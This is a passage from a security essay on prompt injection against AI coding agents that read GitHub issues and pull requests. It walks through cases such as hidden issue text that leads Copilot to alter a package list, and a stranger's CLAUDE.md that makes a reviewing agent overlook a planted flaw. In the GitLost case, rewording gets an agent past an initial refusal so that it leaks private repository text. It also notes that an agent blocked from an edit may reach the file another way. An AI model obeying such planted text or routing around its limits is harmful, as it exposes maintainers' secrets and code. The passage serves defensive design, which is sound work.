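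Trail of Bits, a security company, had shown the same weakness eight months earlier in *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025). The company built a small web application and filed an issue asking for Spanish and French versions. Copilot's pull request added both languages, but because of hidden text in the issue, it also changed one entry in the application's long, machine-generated list of packages so that the application would install a tampered package. If a maintainer merged and deployed the change, the attacker could run commands on the application's server.

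This attack had to get past two human checks, one before the agent started and one after it finished. Trail of Bits chose the package list because programmers rarely read changes to it. The company controlled both the issue and the project, and it didn't report how often the attack worked or test it on independent reviewers. The demonstration therefore shows that such a change can look innocent, but not how many maintainers would miss it.

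Other Copilot products have had similar flaws. eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak* describes how an attacker could leak private code by hiding text in a pull request. The text reached Copilot Chat, which answers questions with the permissions of the person asking. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot flaw in GitHub Codespaces* (2026) describes how hidden text in an issue could take control of Copilot inside Codespaces, GitHub's online development environment. Orca Security, which found that flaw, used it to take over a repository. GitHub and its owner Microsoft have fixed both flaws, but the cases suggest that a safeguard in one product may not protect another that reads the same text by a different route.

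### Vendor responses and later fixes

Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025, rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid him $100. It blocked one program he had used to find the credentials, but Guan points out that other ways to read them remained. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to its agent's standing instructions. In an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan says Google's agent kept the same tools and Anthropic's still had more access than a security reviewer needs. He hadn't tried a full attack after Anthropic's fix.

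GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. After he sent more evidence, it reopened the report, called the exposure an architectural limitation and paid $500. GitHub's current rules for researchers say that it already knows about "invisible" prompt injection. It asks for reports of the agent reaching something outside its assigned repository, or of its changes landing without the required review. GitHub is thus relying mainly on restricting the agent and requiring review of its changes, though it also tries to protect the person who assigns the issue.

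*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the three companies published a warning to users at the time. They also didn't request a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* explains that security scanners won't flag a flaw that has no CVE. Guan told Lyons that some users had set their workflows to keep using a vulnerable version and might never find out.

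More substantial fixes came after researchers from Novee attacked the companies' own repositories. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single untrusted issue could let an attacker steal credentials from Anthropic's and Google's agents in their default configurations. Anthropic released several patches and assigned a CVE. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score and changed which inputs and settings its agent trusts when it runs unattended. These fixes address Novee's findings and may not stop every version of Guan's attack.

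After the first demonstrations, GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent* (2025) that Copilot would act on a pull request comment only if someone with write access mentioned it by name. GitHub says comments from people without write access no longer reach the agent. In principles published in November 2025, GitHub also commits to giving its agents only text that maintainers can see and to trying to remove anything hidden.

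GitHub's documentation gives one kind of hidden text as an example of what the filter keeps from Copilot, and Trail of Bits found in August 2025 that the filter did remove it. But Guan's attack used the same kind of text and got through. He doesn't explain how, and GitHub may have fixed the problem since. A maintainer who relies on the filter can't tell when it fails, because the page looks the same either way.

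### What an approval has to cover

A better design would show the reviewer exactly what the model will receive. If the complaint about the Save button arrived as a public issue, the software could make one plain-text copy of it, display that copy with any invisible characters marked, and send the same copy to the agent. The reviewer would then see any hidden instructions that a filter missed. GitHub took a step in this direction in May 2025, when it began displaying a warning on files that contain certain hidden characters. It advises people to open those files in an editor that reveals them.

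The copy would have to include every field the agent gets, such as the page address and the console log, which could make it long. A reviewer is unlikely to read several pages of log output carefully, so it makes sense to avoid giving the agent fields it doesn't need.

The approval must also apply to a fixed version of the text. Adnan Khan, who later found the flaw in Cline's triage workflow, discovered in May 2025 that an attacker could change an issue in the seconds after a maintainer assigned it to Copilot and before Copilot first read it. Khan stresses in *Copilot or Coconspirator* that even a maintainer who inspected the raw text before assigning the issue would have found nothing wrong, because the hostile text wasn't there yet. GitHub fixed this in July 2025. According to GitHub, Copilot now receives the title, description and comments as they stand at the time of assignment and doesn't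 see later comments.

If the agent has a tool that can fetch the live issue, an edit made an hour after approval could reach the agent as a tool result, even if the software has saved the first version. The software should give the agent the stored copy and require fresh approval before the agent can read any edit or new comment. AgentsRoom's board instead adds later messages from the customer to the agent's brief.

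Next, the reviewer should write or confirm a short brief. For the Save button, it might read, "Find out why saving fails on the settings page and fix the cause. Don't change the password rule." The agent can then tell what the developer has authorised. GitHub offers an optional field for such instructions when someone assigns an issue, but Copilot also receives the issue's text. A hostile sentence in that text could still mislead Copilot, although the brief would make the conflict easier to recognise.

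For the most sensitive projects, the agent could receive only the two-sentence brief, not the original report. The developer would then have to rewrite each report, which the makers of feedback boards want to avoid, but two sentences take less work than a full specification. If a model drafts the brief, the reviewer has to compare it with the original, because the model can turn a stranger's suggestion into an instruction.

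Approving a task shouldn't give the agent any extra permissions. A maintainer who assigns an issue about a button has agreed to have the button fixed, not to let the agent use a secret or create a new workflow. Khan's attack relied on Copilot being able to do more than the maintainer had approved. Copilot could write workflow files, and GitHub required a person to approve any workflow that Copilot started. But an outsider could start the new workflow from another account without approval and obtain the repository's secrets. GitHub closed that route within days of his report.

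Guan recommends deciding in advance which tools and secrets each agent's job requires and withholding everything else, much as a company would for a new employee. If the agent needs more access partway through a task, it can request it separately. The reviewer then has to consider the request on its own merits and can't grant it by accident when approving a bug report.

Finally, a second person should review the code change, because the person who approved the issue already believes the request is harmless and may read the code with that assumption. GitHub prevents whoever asked Copilot for a pull request from approving it, and Copilot cannot approve or merge its own work. These rules ensure a second reviewer only if the repository requires an approval.

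That second opinion may no longer come from a person. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count towards the required number. A project that requires only one approval could then merge a change that just one human had looked at. The announcement also includes a useful rule that ties Copilot's approval to a fixed version of the code, so a new commit cancels it just as it cancels a human approval.

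A review of the finished change comes too late to protect secrets, as in Tenet's demonstration. In Guan's attack on Copilot, the credentials were by then already in a public pull request, where the attacker could copy them whether or not anyone merged it.

### Author's role, label or manual assignment

Software can apply a triage gate by checking the author's role in the project, or by waiting for someone to add a label such as "approved for agent" or assign the item to the agent.

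| Gate | What it establishes | How hostile text can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Author's role | The person who caused the event has a certain level of access | A trusted person starts the agent on a stranger's issue, or copies a stranger's text into their own |
| Label | Someone, or some software, marked the item as ready | The author edits the item after approval, or a misled agent adds the label |
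| Manual assignment | A named person chose this item for the agent | The person can't see all of the text, or doesn't read it closely |

A role check takes no reviewer's time and works well for automatic jobs. GitHub's *About automations* explains that, by default, events from people without write access don't trigger Copilot's automatic runs. That would stop a stranger from starting an agent the way Guan did. But it also excludes most bug reports from the public, and a team that changes the default to include those reports loses the protection.

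The role of the person who triggers an event is also weak evidence of who wrote the text the agent will read. GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) describes how a chosen phrase in a comment can start an investigation of the error logs in an issue. A maintainer with write access might post that comment under a stranger's report. The role check would pass, and the agent would then read the stranger's logs.

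Labels suit a team that wants to approve a batch of reports and run the agent on them later. But a label applies to the issue, not to a particular version of its text. If the author edits the issue before the agent starts, the agent will read the edited text unless the software saves a copy when someone adds the label and gives the agent that copy.

Software may also apply labels. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced controls for agents that label, assign and close issues. An agent can apply a change directly or suggest it for a person to accept, and it rates its confidence in each change. By default, high-confidence changes take effect without review. An agent misled by a hostile report could still be very confident, so its rating is a poor safeguard. GitHub warns that these approvals are "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues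 can skip the suggestion step.

The same controls cover assignments, including those to other agents. A triage agent could read a stranger's report and assign it to a coding agent, with no person involved. A label or assignment therefore counts as human approval only if the software checks that a person made it.

Manual assignment is the best choice for most public queues. It identifies who approved the work, and GitHub records that person as co-author of Copilot's changes. It is also a natural time to save the text and write the brief. Adding a role check can limit who may assign items and whose later comments the agent may read.

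### Delay and tired reviewers

A report that arrives on Friday evening may have to wait until Monday for approval. This hardly matters for a broken button, but teams often adopt agents so that work can continue overnight. Approvals later in the process also cause delays. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (GitHub, 2026) describes a setting that lets administrators allow Copilot's code to run in a workflow without approval. GitHub acknowledges the risk to secrets but says that waiting delays the test results.

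Khan expected developers to tire of these approvals and write software to grant them. The first look at the issue would then be the only human check before the agent's code runs. GitHub's setting has much the same effect without the developer writing any software.

The best evidence on tired reviewers comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requested actions are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts. In a more informative controlled experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

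Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which uses a classifier to approve or block each action, stopped 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed steady throughout.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check its default. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, and maintainers who have to live with the consequences might be more careful. But the commands were clearly dangerous, while an attacker would try to make a request look ordinary. The 13.6% is strong evidence against counting on a person to notice one bad prompt among dozens, though it is not an estimate of how often a triage reviewer would catch a hostile issue.

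Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work they did.

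People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject many of these plans because they prefer another method, not for security reasons. But the rejections suggest that users read plans and think about them, as reviewers need to do with issues in a triage step.

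This is a reason to ask for fewer, broader approvals. Suppose an agent works through 40 reports and needs permission for 30 actions on each. A reviewer who approved every action would make 1,200 decisions, while one who approved only each report and each finished change would make 80 and could spend several minutes on each. Permission rules and an automated check would then have to handle the individual commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

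The time saved is valuable only if reviewers use it. technicalstrat expects twelve summaries a minute, which leaves five seconds for each, hardly enough to read a report, let alone question it. A second reviewer doesn't make up for that speed, because if two people each independently caught 13.6% of hostile items, together they would catch about 25%. Limiting how many items can wait for approval at once, and letting low-priority reports wait longer, would probably help more.

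### Harmful requests that look reasonable

A reviewer can read every word of a report and still approve a harmful change, such as a customer's suggestion to remove a password rule. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to know why the rule exists, so it helps to send reports about logins, payments or permissions to someone who knows that part of the code.

The brief helps because it makes the reviewer decide what the agent should do. A reviewer who has to write "remove the password rule" in their own words may be more likely to question the change than one who clicks a button beside the customer's text. The brief can also limit the first task to finding the cause and require separate approval for the repair.

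Some harm is visible only in the finished change. The request for Spanish and French in the Trail of Bits demonstration was reasonable, and no brief based on the visible text would have ruled out adding a translation package. GitHub now checks new packages that Copilot adds against a database of known malicious ones, but this might miss a package that an attacker had just made. The second reviewer would have to notice the altered entry in the package list, so software should flag changes to package lists, workflows and login code instead of leaving the reviewer to find them among hundreds of routine lines.

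## GitInject and the files that instruct or configure the agent

Flagging a change to a sensitive file still leaves the decision to a reviewer who may be tired. For some files, most clearly those that instruct or configure the agent, it is safer to stop the agent from making the change at all. GitInject (Isbarov et al.) found that six of nine models ignored an instruction in the text of a pull request but obeyed the same instruction in one of these files.

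### Attacks on live workflows

GitInject is a program that attacks GitHub workflows under real conditions. For each test, it creates a repository that the researchers own, installs a workflow, opens a pull request or issue containing the attack, and waits for the agent to finish. It then checks what happened and deletes the repository. The study, published in June 2026, used five workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Every agent started without a maintainer's approval. The attacker could only open pull requests and issues or comment on them, as any stranger can on a public project.

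The eleven attacks tried to steal a credential, make a reviewing agent overlook a planted flaw, list the owner's private repositories or run up the owner's bill. The researchers ran each attack five times on each model they tried it on. An ordinary program could check the repository for signs of a stolen credential, such as a comment containing it. When the attack aimed to hide a flaw, the only evidence of success was a review that didn't mention it, so a second model judged the review and the researchers checked every verdict themselves. That check was sensible because text that misleads one model might also mislead the model that judges it.

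Live tests are slow, but simulations predicted their results badly. The researchers compared 69 attack routes with the predictions of three simulated benchmarks, none of which was designed to imitate GitHub. Fourteen of the routes worked on GitHub. AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks that Nasr and colleagues used, failed to predict ten of the fourteen, and the other two benchmarks failed to predict any. The simulators had no copy of the access token that a real workflow leaves on its machine, so an agent that looked for it found nothing. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight routes that GitHub or the agent's sandbox blocked.

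GitHub's own rules can also determine whether an attack works. In one experiment, text in a test's error message led Claude to move a release label to unreviewed code, which anyone relying on that label would have received. This worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account. GitHub never started the workflow when the attempt came from an outsider's account, so the researchers didn't count it among their eleven attacks.

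### Results by route

The eleven attacks gave 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 of these worked on at least one model.

| Route | Combinations tried | Worked on at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instruction file added by a pull request | 7 | 7 |
| Pull request text, to steal a credential or hide a flaw | 6 | 3 |
| Issue text, to steal a credential or list private repositories | 6 | 1 |
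| Pull request text, to run up the bill | 4 | 4 |

Only one of the issue attacks succeeded, which is encouraging for a queue of bug reports. It got Cline, running the old and small GPT-4o mini, to list the owner's private repositories in its reply. But the low count probably reflects these particular requests more than issues in general. The attacks asked for things that look suspicious, such as an access token, while Singh and colleagues had far more success with issues that asked for routine work like installing a package.

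The billing attack worked on every agent because it required nothing forbidden. A very long pull request makes the agent read and write a lot, and the owner pays for it. Isbarov and colleagues measured a cost per pull request of $1.11 when Claude complied and $0.32 when it refused. A hundred such pull requests would therefore cost the owner between $32 and $111, and the attacker nothing. Better training can't do much about this, but the owner can reduce the cost by limiting the size of submissions and the number of runs per account.

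The results for instruction files depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks that used a file, while older models from the same companies obeyed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, resisted the attacks in ordinary text but obeyed both file attacks. For the Gemini tests, the researchers also changed the trigger in Google's published example workflow so that pull requests from strangers could reach its secrets, which made the set-up riskier. Google documents this option with a security warning.

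### The same instruction in two places

Coding agents look for instruction files in the project they are working on. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, Codex reads AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md. Developers use these files to explain how to run the tests or which coding style to follow, but a stranger can also supply one.

1. The stranger opens a pull request that adds or changes the instruction file.
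2. The workflow downloads the project as it would look after the merge, including the stranger's file.
3. The agent's software finds the file and loads it as the project's own instructions.
4. The agent reviews the pull request under instructions that came with it.

Nobody has to merge anything for this to work.

In one attack, the pull request added a security module with a flaw in how it compared secret tokens. Claude found the flaw when there was no instruction file. When the pull request also included a CLAUDE.md that put such comparisons outside the scope of the review, Claude reported that the comparisons were fine and commented only on other matters.

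To test whether placing the instruction in a file mattered, the researchers moved it into the pull request description and kept the model and workflow the same. They did this for two attacks on each of the seven models that had followed an instruction in a file. In ten of the fourteen comparisons, the instruction worked only in the file. In the other four, it worked in both places. The rate of ten in fourteen covers only these seven vulnerable models, and including the two models that resisted every attack makes it ten in eighteen.

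Wording doesn't seem to explain the gap. The researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty worked in the file but failed in the description. The file attacks also worked every time in Claude Code workflows on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But on Hugging Face, the token theft also worked from the description. The researchers suspect that the agent there doesn't separate the two levels of trust, but they didn't test this.

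Each test had only five runs, so a result of none out of five is still compatible with an attack that works up to 43% of the time. The researchers also reported their findings to the providers, who may have changed their products since. But the contrast between the two routes is consistent enough that neither point casts much doubt on it.

The likely explanation is that these models had been trained to treat pull request text as untrusted, while the surrounding software instructed them to follow the file. Anthropic's workflow instructs Claude to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. Once the software loads a stranger's file as CLAUDE.md, the model cannot reliably distinguish it from one the owner wrote. Whether the agent treats a text as instructions therefore depends partly on the file name, which a stranger can choose.

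Someone who can file bug reports but can't change the project's files could still mislead the agent into adding their instruction to CLAUDE.md. Every later session, including those on unrelated reports, would then start with that instruction until somebody noticed. Anthropic explains that the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode isn't given the contents of files and web pages the agent reads, which protects it from hostile text. But the classifier is given CLAUDE.md, so an altered version could influence both the agent and the check on its actions.

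### Which files to protect

A protected path is a file or folder that the agent's software prevents the agent from changing. The agent's instruction files are one example, but changes to several other kinds of file can do as much damage.

| Files | Examples | What a harmful change could do | What to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instructions | CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, GEMINI.md | Direct every later session | Writes |
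| Tool settings | .mcp.json, the .claude and .codex folders | Start a program or loosen the agent's limits | Writes |
| Workflow definitions | .github/workflows | Run code on GitHub with access to secrets | Writes |
| Hooks | .husky, .pre-commit-config.yaml | Run code whenever a developer commits | Writes |
| Dependency manifests | package.json and lock files | Install an attacker's package | Writes |
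| Login and payment code | The file with the password rule | Let strangers in or redirect money | Writes |
| Files holding secrets | .env, private keys | Connect the application to the wrong service | Reads and writes |

Hooks here are scripts that run at certain moments, such as just before a commit. Dependency manifests list the outside packages that a project installs, and the Trail of Bits demonstration altered one of these manifests. The second row is also a practical concern, since most of Singh and colleagues' attacks on agents' safety settings worked.

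The agent needs to read most of these files but not write to them. It can't fix the Save button without knowing which packages the project uses, and it can't follow the project's rules without reading them. Secrets are different because read access is enough to expose them. Even if a password file is read-only, someone can still get the password by misleading the agent into repeating it, as in the GitLost case.

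The sample settings in OpenAI's *Permissions* show both kinds of block. The agent may write to most of the project, but it may only read the folder that configures the development machine, and it may not open files whose names end in .env. Codex's cloud version goes further. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, secrets that the developer configures for it are available during package installation and removed before the agent starts. Where possible, removing secrets is better than forbidding the agent to read them, because it can't read what isn't there.

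By default, Claude Code and Codex protect only some of these files, covering the agent's settings but not its instructions. Claude Code protects .git, .claude, .husky, .mcp.json and the settings files of several package managers. It doesn't protect a CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder, the workflow definitions or package.json. Codex makes .git, .agents and .codex read-only but leaves AGENTS.md writable.

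Claude Code's protection is also weaker than the name suggests. In manual mode, it asks the user before writing to one of these paths. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the write, and in the mode that bypasses permission checks, the write goes ahead without review. To block changes to a file in all three modes, a developer has to add a deny rule.

### Prompts, permission rules, sandboxes and merge rules

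Suppose the developer wants to ensure that no bug report leads to a change in the file that contains the password rule. There are four common ways to enforce this, and they fail in different circumstances.

| Method | What enforces it | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt | The model | Whatever the model remembers and respects | A misled model may ignore it |
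| Permission rules | The agent's software | Built-in tools and the commands it recognises | A script can change the file indirectly |
| Sandbox | The operating system | Programs that the agent starts | Some tools run outside it |
| Required review | The code-hosting service | Every change that reaches the main branch | It comes after the agent has acted |

The developer could write "don't change the password rule" in the prompt. This helps an honest agent understand the task, and Claude Code's classifier also treats it as a reason to block an action. But the software doesn't store the sentence as a rule, so it can be lost during a long session like any other early instruction. Anthropic states that instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md don't change what Claude Code allows.

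A permission rule is firmer because Claude Code itself refuses the edit. A deny rule also takes precedence over any allow rule, with one exception. On a machine with neither an organisation's managed settings nor its login, an add-on called a mod can approve a call that the developer's rule denies.

The larger gap is that a coding agent can change files without the edit tool, by running commands. A command can start a short program that opens the password file and rewrites it. Even an agent with no hostile intent could do this. If it believes the customer and finds the edit tool blocked, it may look for another way to finish the job, as it would after any other error.

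Anthropic has closed part of this gap. In current versions of Claude Code, a rule against editing a file also applies to common commands that change files and to commands that save their output in one. It doesn't apply to a program that opens the file itself, so a code formatter or package manager could change a protected file without anyone intending it. Rules against reading have a similar gap, since a command that searches a whole folder can print a line from a secret file without naming it. The University of Vermont gives its staff a general warning that a control on one of these paths doesn't automatically cover the other.

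A sandbox closes the gap because the operating system checks every attempt to open a file, whichever program makes it. Anthropic says the limits apply to every command Claude Code runs and any programs it starts. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the paths from the developer's editing rules to it, so one rule can cover both the edit tool and the script. OpenAI likewise applies Codex's sandbox to test runners, package managers and Codex's built-in file operations.

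By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write anywhere in the project, including the password file, and read almost anything on the computer, so a developer who turns it on still has to list the exceptions. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. A developer who leaves an agent to work through a queue overnight should turn off both behaviours in the settings.

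Codex offers a similar choice. A developer can keep the sandbox and tell Codex never to ask for approval, so any action the sandbox blocks stays blocked. A developer can also let a second model answer approval requests. OpenAI says this reviewer doesn't weaken protected paths, so the agent's limits stay the same.

Sandboxes don't cover everything an agent can do. Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside its sandbox and depend on the permission rules, so a developer needs both the sandbox and the rules. A connected tool that edits files directly on GitHub doesn't touch the developer's disk, so a local sandbox doesn't block those edits.

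Rules at the code-hosting service cover that case because they apply to the finished change, however the agent made it. GitHub lets a project name code owners, the people responsible for particular files, and require their approval before a change to those files can merge. The owner of the login code would then see any change to the password rule, whether it came from the edit tool, a script or a connector. The list of owners should have an owner too, or an agent could propose removing a name from it and the change could merge without an owner's approval.

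This works only if every change has to go through a pull request. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent push to any ordinary branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one. Anthropic notes that the hosting service's branch protection still applies, but a small project may not have set it up.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside workflows, applies a stricter check to an agent's patch before creating or updating a pull request. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, it blocks patches that change dependency manifests, agent instruction files or the repository's security configuration by default, though projects can choose another policy. GitHub gives prompt injection as one of the reasons. The default covers the instruction files that the lists for Claude Code and Codex leave out.

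Checks on the finished change come too late to prevent some kinds of harm. The agent may already have sent a secret somewhere, or written to storage that a more privileged job uses, as in the Cline incident. A required review is probably the most dependable of the four methods for the password rule, which has no effect until somebody deploys the new code. The sandbox matters more for tool settings, which can take effect as soon as the agent restarts.

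### Instruction files from the trusted branch

Required review doesn't stop the attack in GitInject, because the agent obeys a file in an outsider's pull request before anyone approves it. The remedy is to load the agent's instructions and settings from a branch that outsiders can't change.

Anthropic had to make this repair for tool settings. Claude Code Action, its workflow for GitHub, used to read the .mcp.json file from the pull request and start whatever tools the file listed. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, the entry in the US government's database of security flaws, a stranger could use this to run any program on the workflow's machine and take its secrets. The software started the program by itself, so the attacker didn't need to fool the model. The flaw also applied when a trusted user asked Claude to look at the pull request, so human approval didn't prevent the attack.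 Version 1.0.74 restores .mcp.json and the .claude folder from the branch that the pull request is meant to join. The entry doesn't mention a CLAUDE.md in the main folder, so a maintainer should check how the installed version treats that file.

GitHub applies the same principle to workflows. With the pull_request_target trigger, GitHub takes the workflow definition from the project's default branch, and the standard download step fetches the code from there too. This makes it reasonable to give the workflow access to secrets, as long as it doesn't then download the stranger's version. In June, GitHub (2026) added a protection against that mistake. A project can opt out, but the setting has "unsafe" in its name so that reviewers will notice it.

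A reviewing agent still needs to see what the stranger changed. The software can give it the changed lines as text and load the agent's instructions and settings from the default branch. Then, if the pull request changes CLAUDE.md, the agent reads the change as part of the material under review. This doesn't guarantee safety, but most of the models in GitInject refused the stranger's instruction when it reached them this way.

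Downloading from the trusted branch leaves out the stranger's files whatever their names, so it is more reliable than deleting known instruction files from the stranger's version. Deletion did work when Isbarov and colleagues tested it. Removing all files of the type that CLAUDE.md belongs to stopped every attack that used an instruction file. But vendors keep adding new kinds of files, so a list of names that is complete today may miss something after the next update. Gemini CLI can also load commands from another type of file in the project, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written as ordinary programs. The researchers haven't tested either as a route for attack.

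For a queue of bug reports, the equivalent precaution is to start each report from a fresh copy of the default branch. Otherwise, if the agent changed an instruction file while working on the third report, it could follow the changed instructions on the fourth.

### The cost to honest work and the files left open

Isbarov and colleagues also measured how several defences affected useful work. They used five ordinary review tasks and the nine attacks that arrive through a pull request.

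| Defence | Useful tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't leave the project's access token on the machine | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's commands | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove files of the same type as CLAUDE.md | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| These three together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| All four together | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
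| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |

The first defence takes one line in the workflow and blocks no useful work, so there is little reason to omit it. Restricting the agent to trusted authors scored perfectly because all nine attacks came from outsiders, whom it refuses to serve. The last row shows the risk of relying on review at the merge. The agent could no longer merge a harmful change, but it still told the maintainers that the change was fine, and a person who trusts that advice may merge it. The differences in the middle column are rough because there were only five useful tasks.

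Protected paths have a drawback, because some real bugs are in protected files. The Save button may fail because the login code ends sessions too early, or because an outside package needs an update. An agent that can't edit either file should describe the repair and leave it to a person. It might instead patch the settings page to hide the symptom, so the developer should tell it in advance that a diagnosis is an acceptable result.

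Sometimes the developer will want the agent to make the repair after all. In Claude Code, a narrower permission can't override a deny rule, so the developer has to change the rule itself and restore it afterwards. This is a nuisance, but it makes the exception a deliberate decision about one file. It also gives teams a reason to keep the list of protected files short, because if the agent runs into one on every second report, somebody will probably switch the protection off.

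Conversely, a harmful change can avoid every protected file. The flawed security module in GitInject was a new file among the project's ordinary source code. A rule naming the existing login files wouldn't have matched it, though a rule for a whole folder might have. The settings page is also ordinary code, but it may handle the customer's new password, and one added line could record that password where others can read it.

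A read-only workflow definition can still run files that the agent can edit. The workflow usually runs the project's tests, and an agent that fixes bugs has to be able to edit tests. Any code it writes there will run on GitHub with whatever access the workflow has. Isbarov and colleagues make the similar point that restricting commands doesn't rule out a harmful file that something else runs later. The workflow that tests an agent's branch should therefore have no secrets and no permission to publish, even when nobody can change its definition.

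## GitLost and the need to limit what an agent can read

A protected path stops an agent from changing a file, but an agent that can read the file can still reveal its contents. Noma Security demonstrated this in July 2026 with an attack it named GitLost. An agent with read-only access to GitHub fetched text from a private repository, and the text ended up in a public comment. The agent was running in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub had designed to account for misled agents.

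### Reading and writing as separate jobs

GitHub released Agentic Workflows as a technical preview in February 2026 and as a public preview in June. A project's owner writes instructions for an agent in a file, using ordinary language, to have it do tasks such as answering new issues. Settings at the top of the file determine what starts the workflow, what the agent may read and which changes it may propose. The owner can choose Copilot, Claude, Codex or Gemini as the agent.

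GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent "will try to read and write state that it shouldn't", so the agent never writes to GitHub directly. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a run as follows.

1. An event, such as a new issue, triggers the workflow. Software checks whether the person responsible may start it and cleans the text, for example by removing links to unapproved sites.
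2. The agent starts with read-only access to GitHub. It runs in a closed-off environment that can reach only approved internet addresses, and other programs hold the tokens it needs.
3. When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, the software stores the proposal.
4. After the agent finishes, a second AI model examines the proposals for leaked secrets, harmful code and breaches of policy. If it finds any, the run stops.
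5. Ordinary software enforces the owner's limits, such as a maximum number of pull requests, and strips unwanted content.
6. A separate job, with permission for that kind of change only, carries out what remains.

GitHub also filters what the agent reads. In a public repository, the agent's GitHub tools by default return only content from owners, members and collaborators. An owner who wants the agent to handle bug reports from the public has to loosen that filter or have a trusted person approve individual reports with a label.

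### An issue from a sales executive

Levi's *GitLost* describes the workflow that Noma attacked. It started when an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and body, and posted a comment in reply. The agent could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that all the repositories belonged to Noma.

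Noma's issue looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting. Its requests included the README (the file that introduces a project) from a public repository and a private one. The agent fetched both, and the workflow posted them publicly. The private README held only a line or two of test text, but the agent could have fetched any file its token allowed it to read.

The model refused the request at first, but Levi tried variations until a small change of wording got an answer. mcp.directory's *GitLost*, an article that examines the demonstration's public files, presents the new wording as a way past the second model, which checks proposals. Levi's description fits the agent's model better, since he writes about a change from refusing to answering. If the second model was switched on, it evidently didn't stop the comment either. It looks for things like passwords and malicious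 code, which an ordinary README doesn't contain.

The demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work. The press accounts don't give the number of attempts, and they disagree about which model was used. Expert Insights names Copilot, but the workflow file that mcp.directory reproduces, which is probably better evidence, selects Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models might refuse more often.

It is also unclear whether a stranger could have done the same. Levi says the attacker needs no access and only has to open an issue. But GitHub's default filter should keep a stranger's issue from the agent's tools, and mcp.directory doesn't explain how Noma's issue got through. If Noma filed it from an account with access to the repository, the filter would have let it through.

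The issue also had to be assigned. Levi says an automation did this, but mcp.directory says the researchers did it themselves. Unlike in Guan's attack on Copilot, the request was visible, so a maintainer who read the issue before assigning it could have noticed a question about a private file. Levi reports that the attack also works with other triggers, some of which don't require an assignment.

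### What Noma had added to the defaults

Most of the workflow's settings were cautious.

| Setting | GitHub's default | Noma's demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| The workflow's own repository | Read-only | Read-only |
| Other repositories | Public ones only | Private ones too, through an added token |
| Limit on which repositories the tools may read | None beyond the token's own reach | Apparently unchanged |
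| Public comments | None until the owner allows them | One comment per run |

By default, an agent can't read another private repository unless the owner supplies a token or an equivalent credential, according to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*. The agent could then use everything the token gives access to, unless the owner also set a narrower limit. GitHub's instructions for creating a token say the owner can choose either selected repositories or all of them.

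A reviewer could easily miss the added access. The settings that mcp.directory reproduces list read access to the workflow's own repository and no broader token. But GitHub lets owners store such a token under a reserved name, and the system uses it even if it isn't referenced in the workflow file. Whether or not Noma did it this way, a reviewer has to check the repository's stored secrets as well as the workflow file.

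Several developers objected that this was Noma's mistake and not a flaw in GitHub. One pointed out on the demonstration issue that Levi had created the token, given it access to private repositories and handed it to an AI. mcp.directory accepts these facts but replies that any demonstration has to set up the conditions it is testing. It says the important question is how many organisations have a similar set-up, and guesses that the answer is "more than zero".

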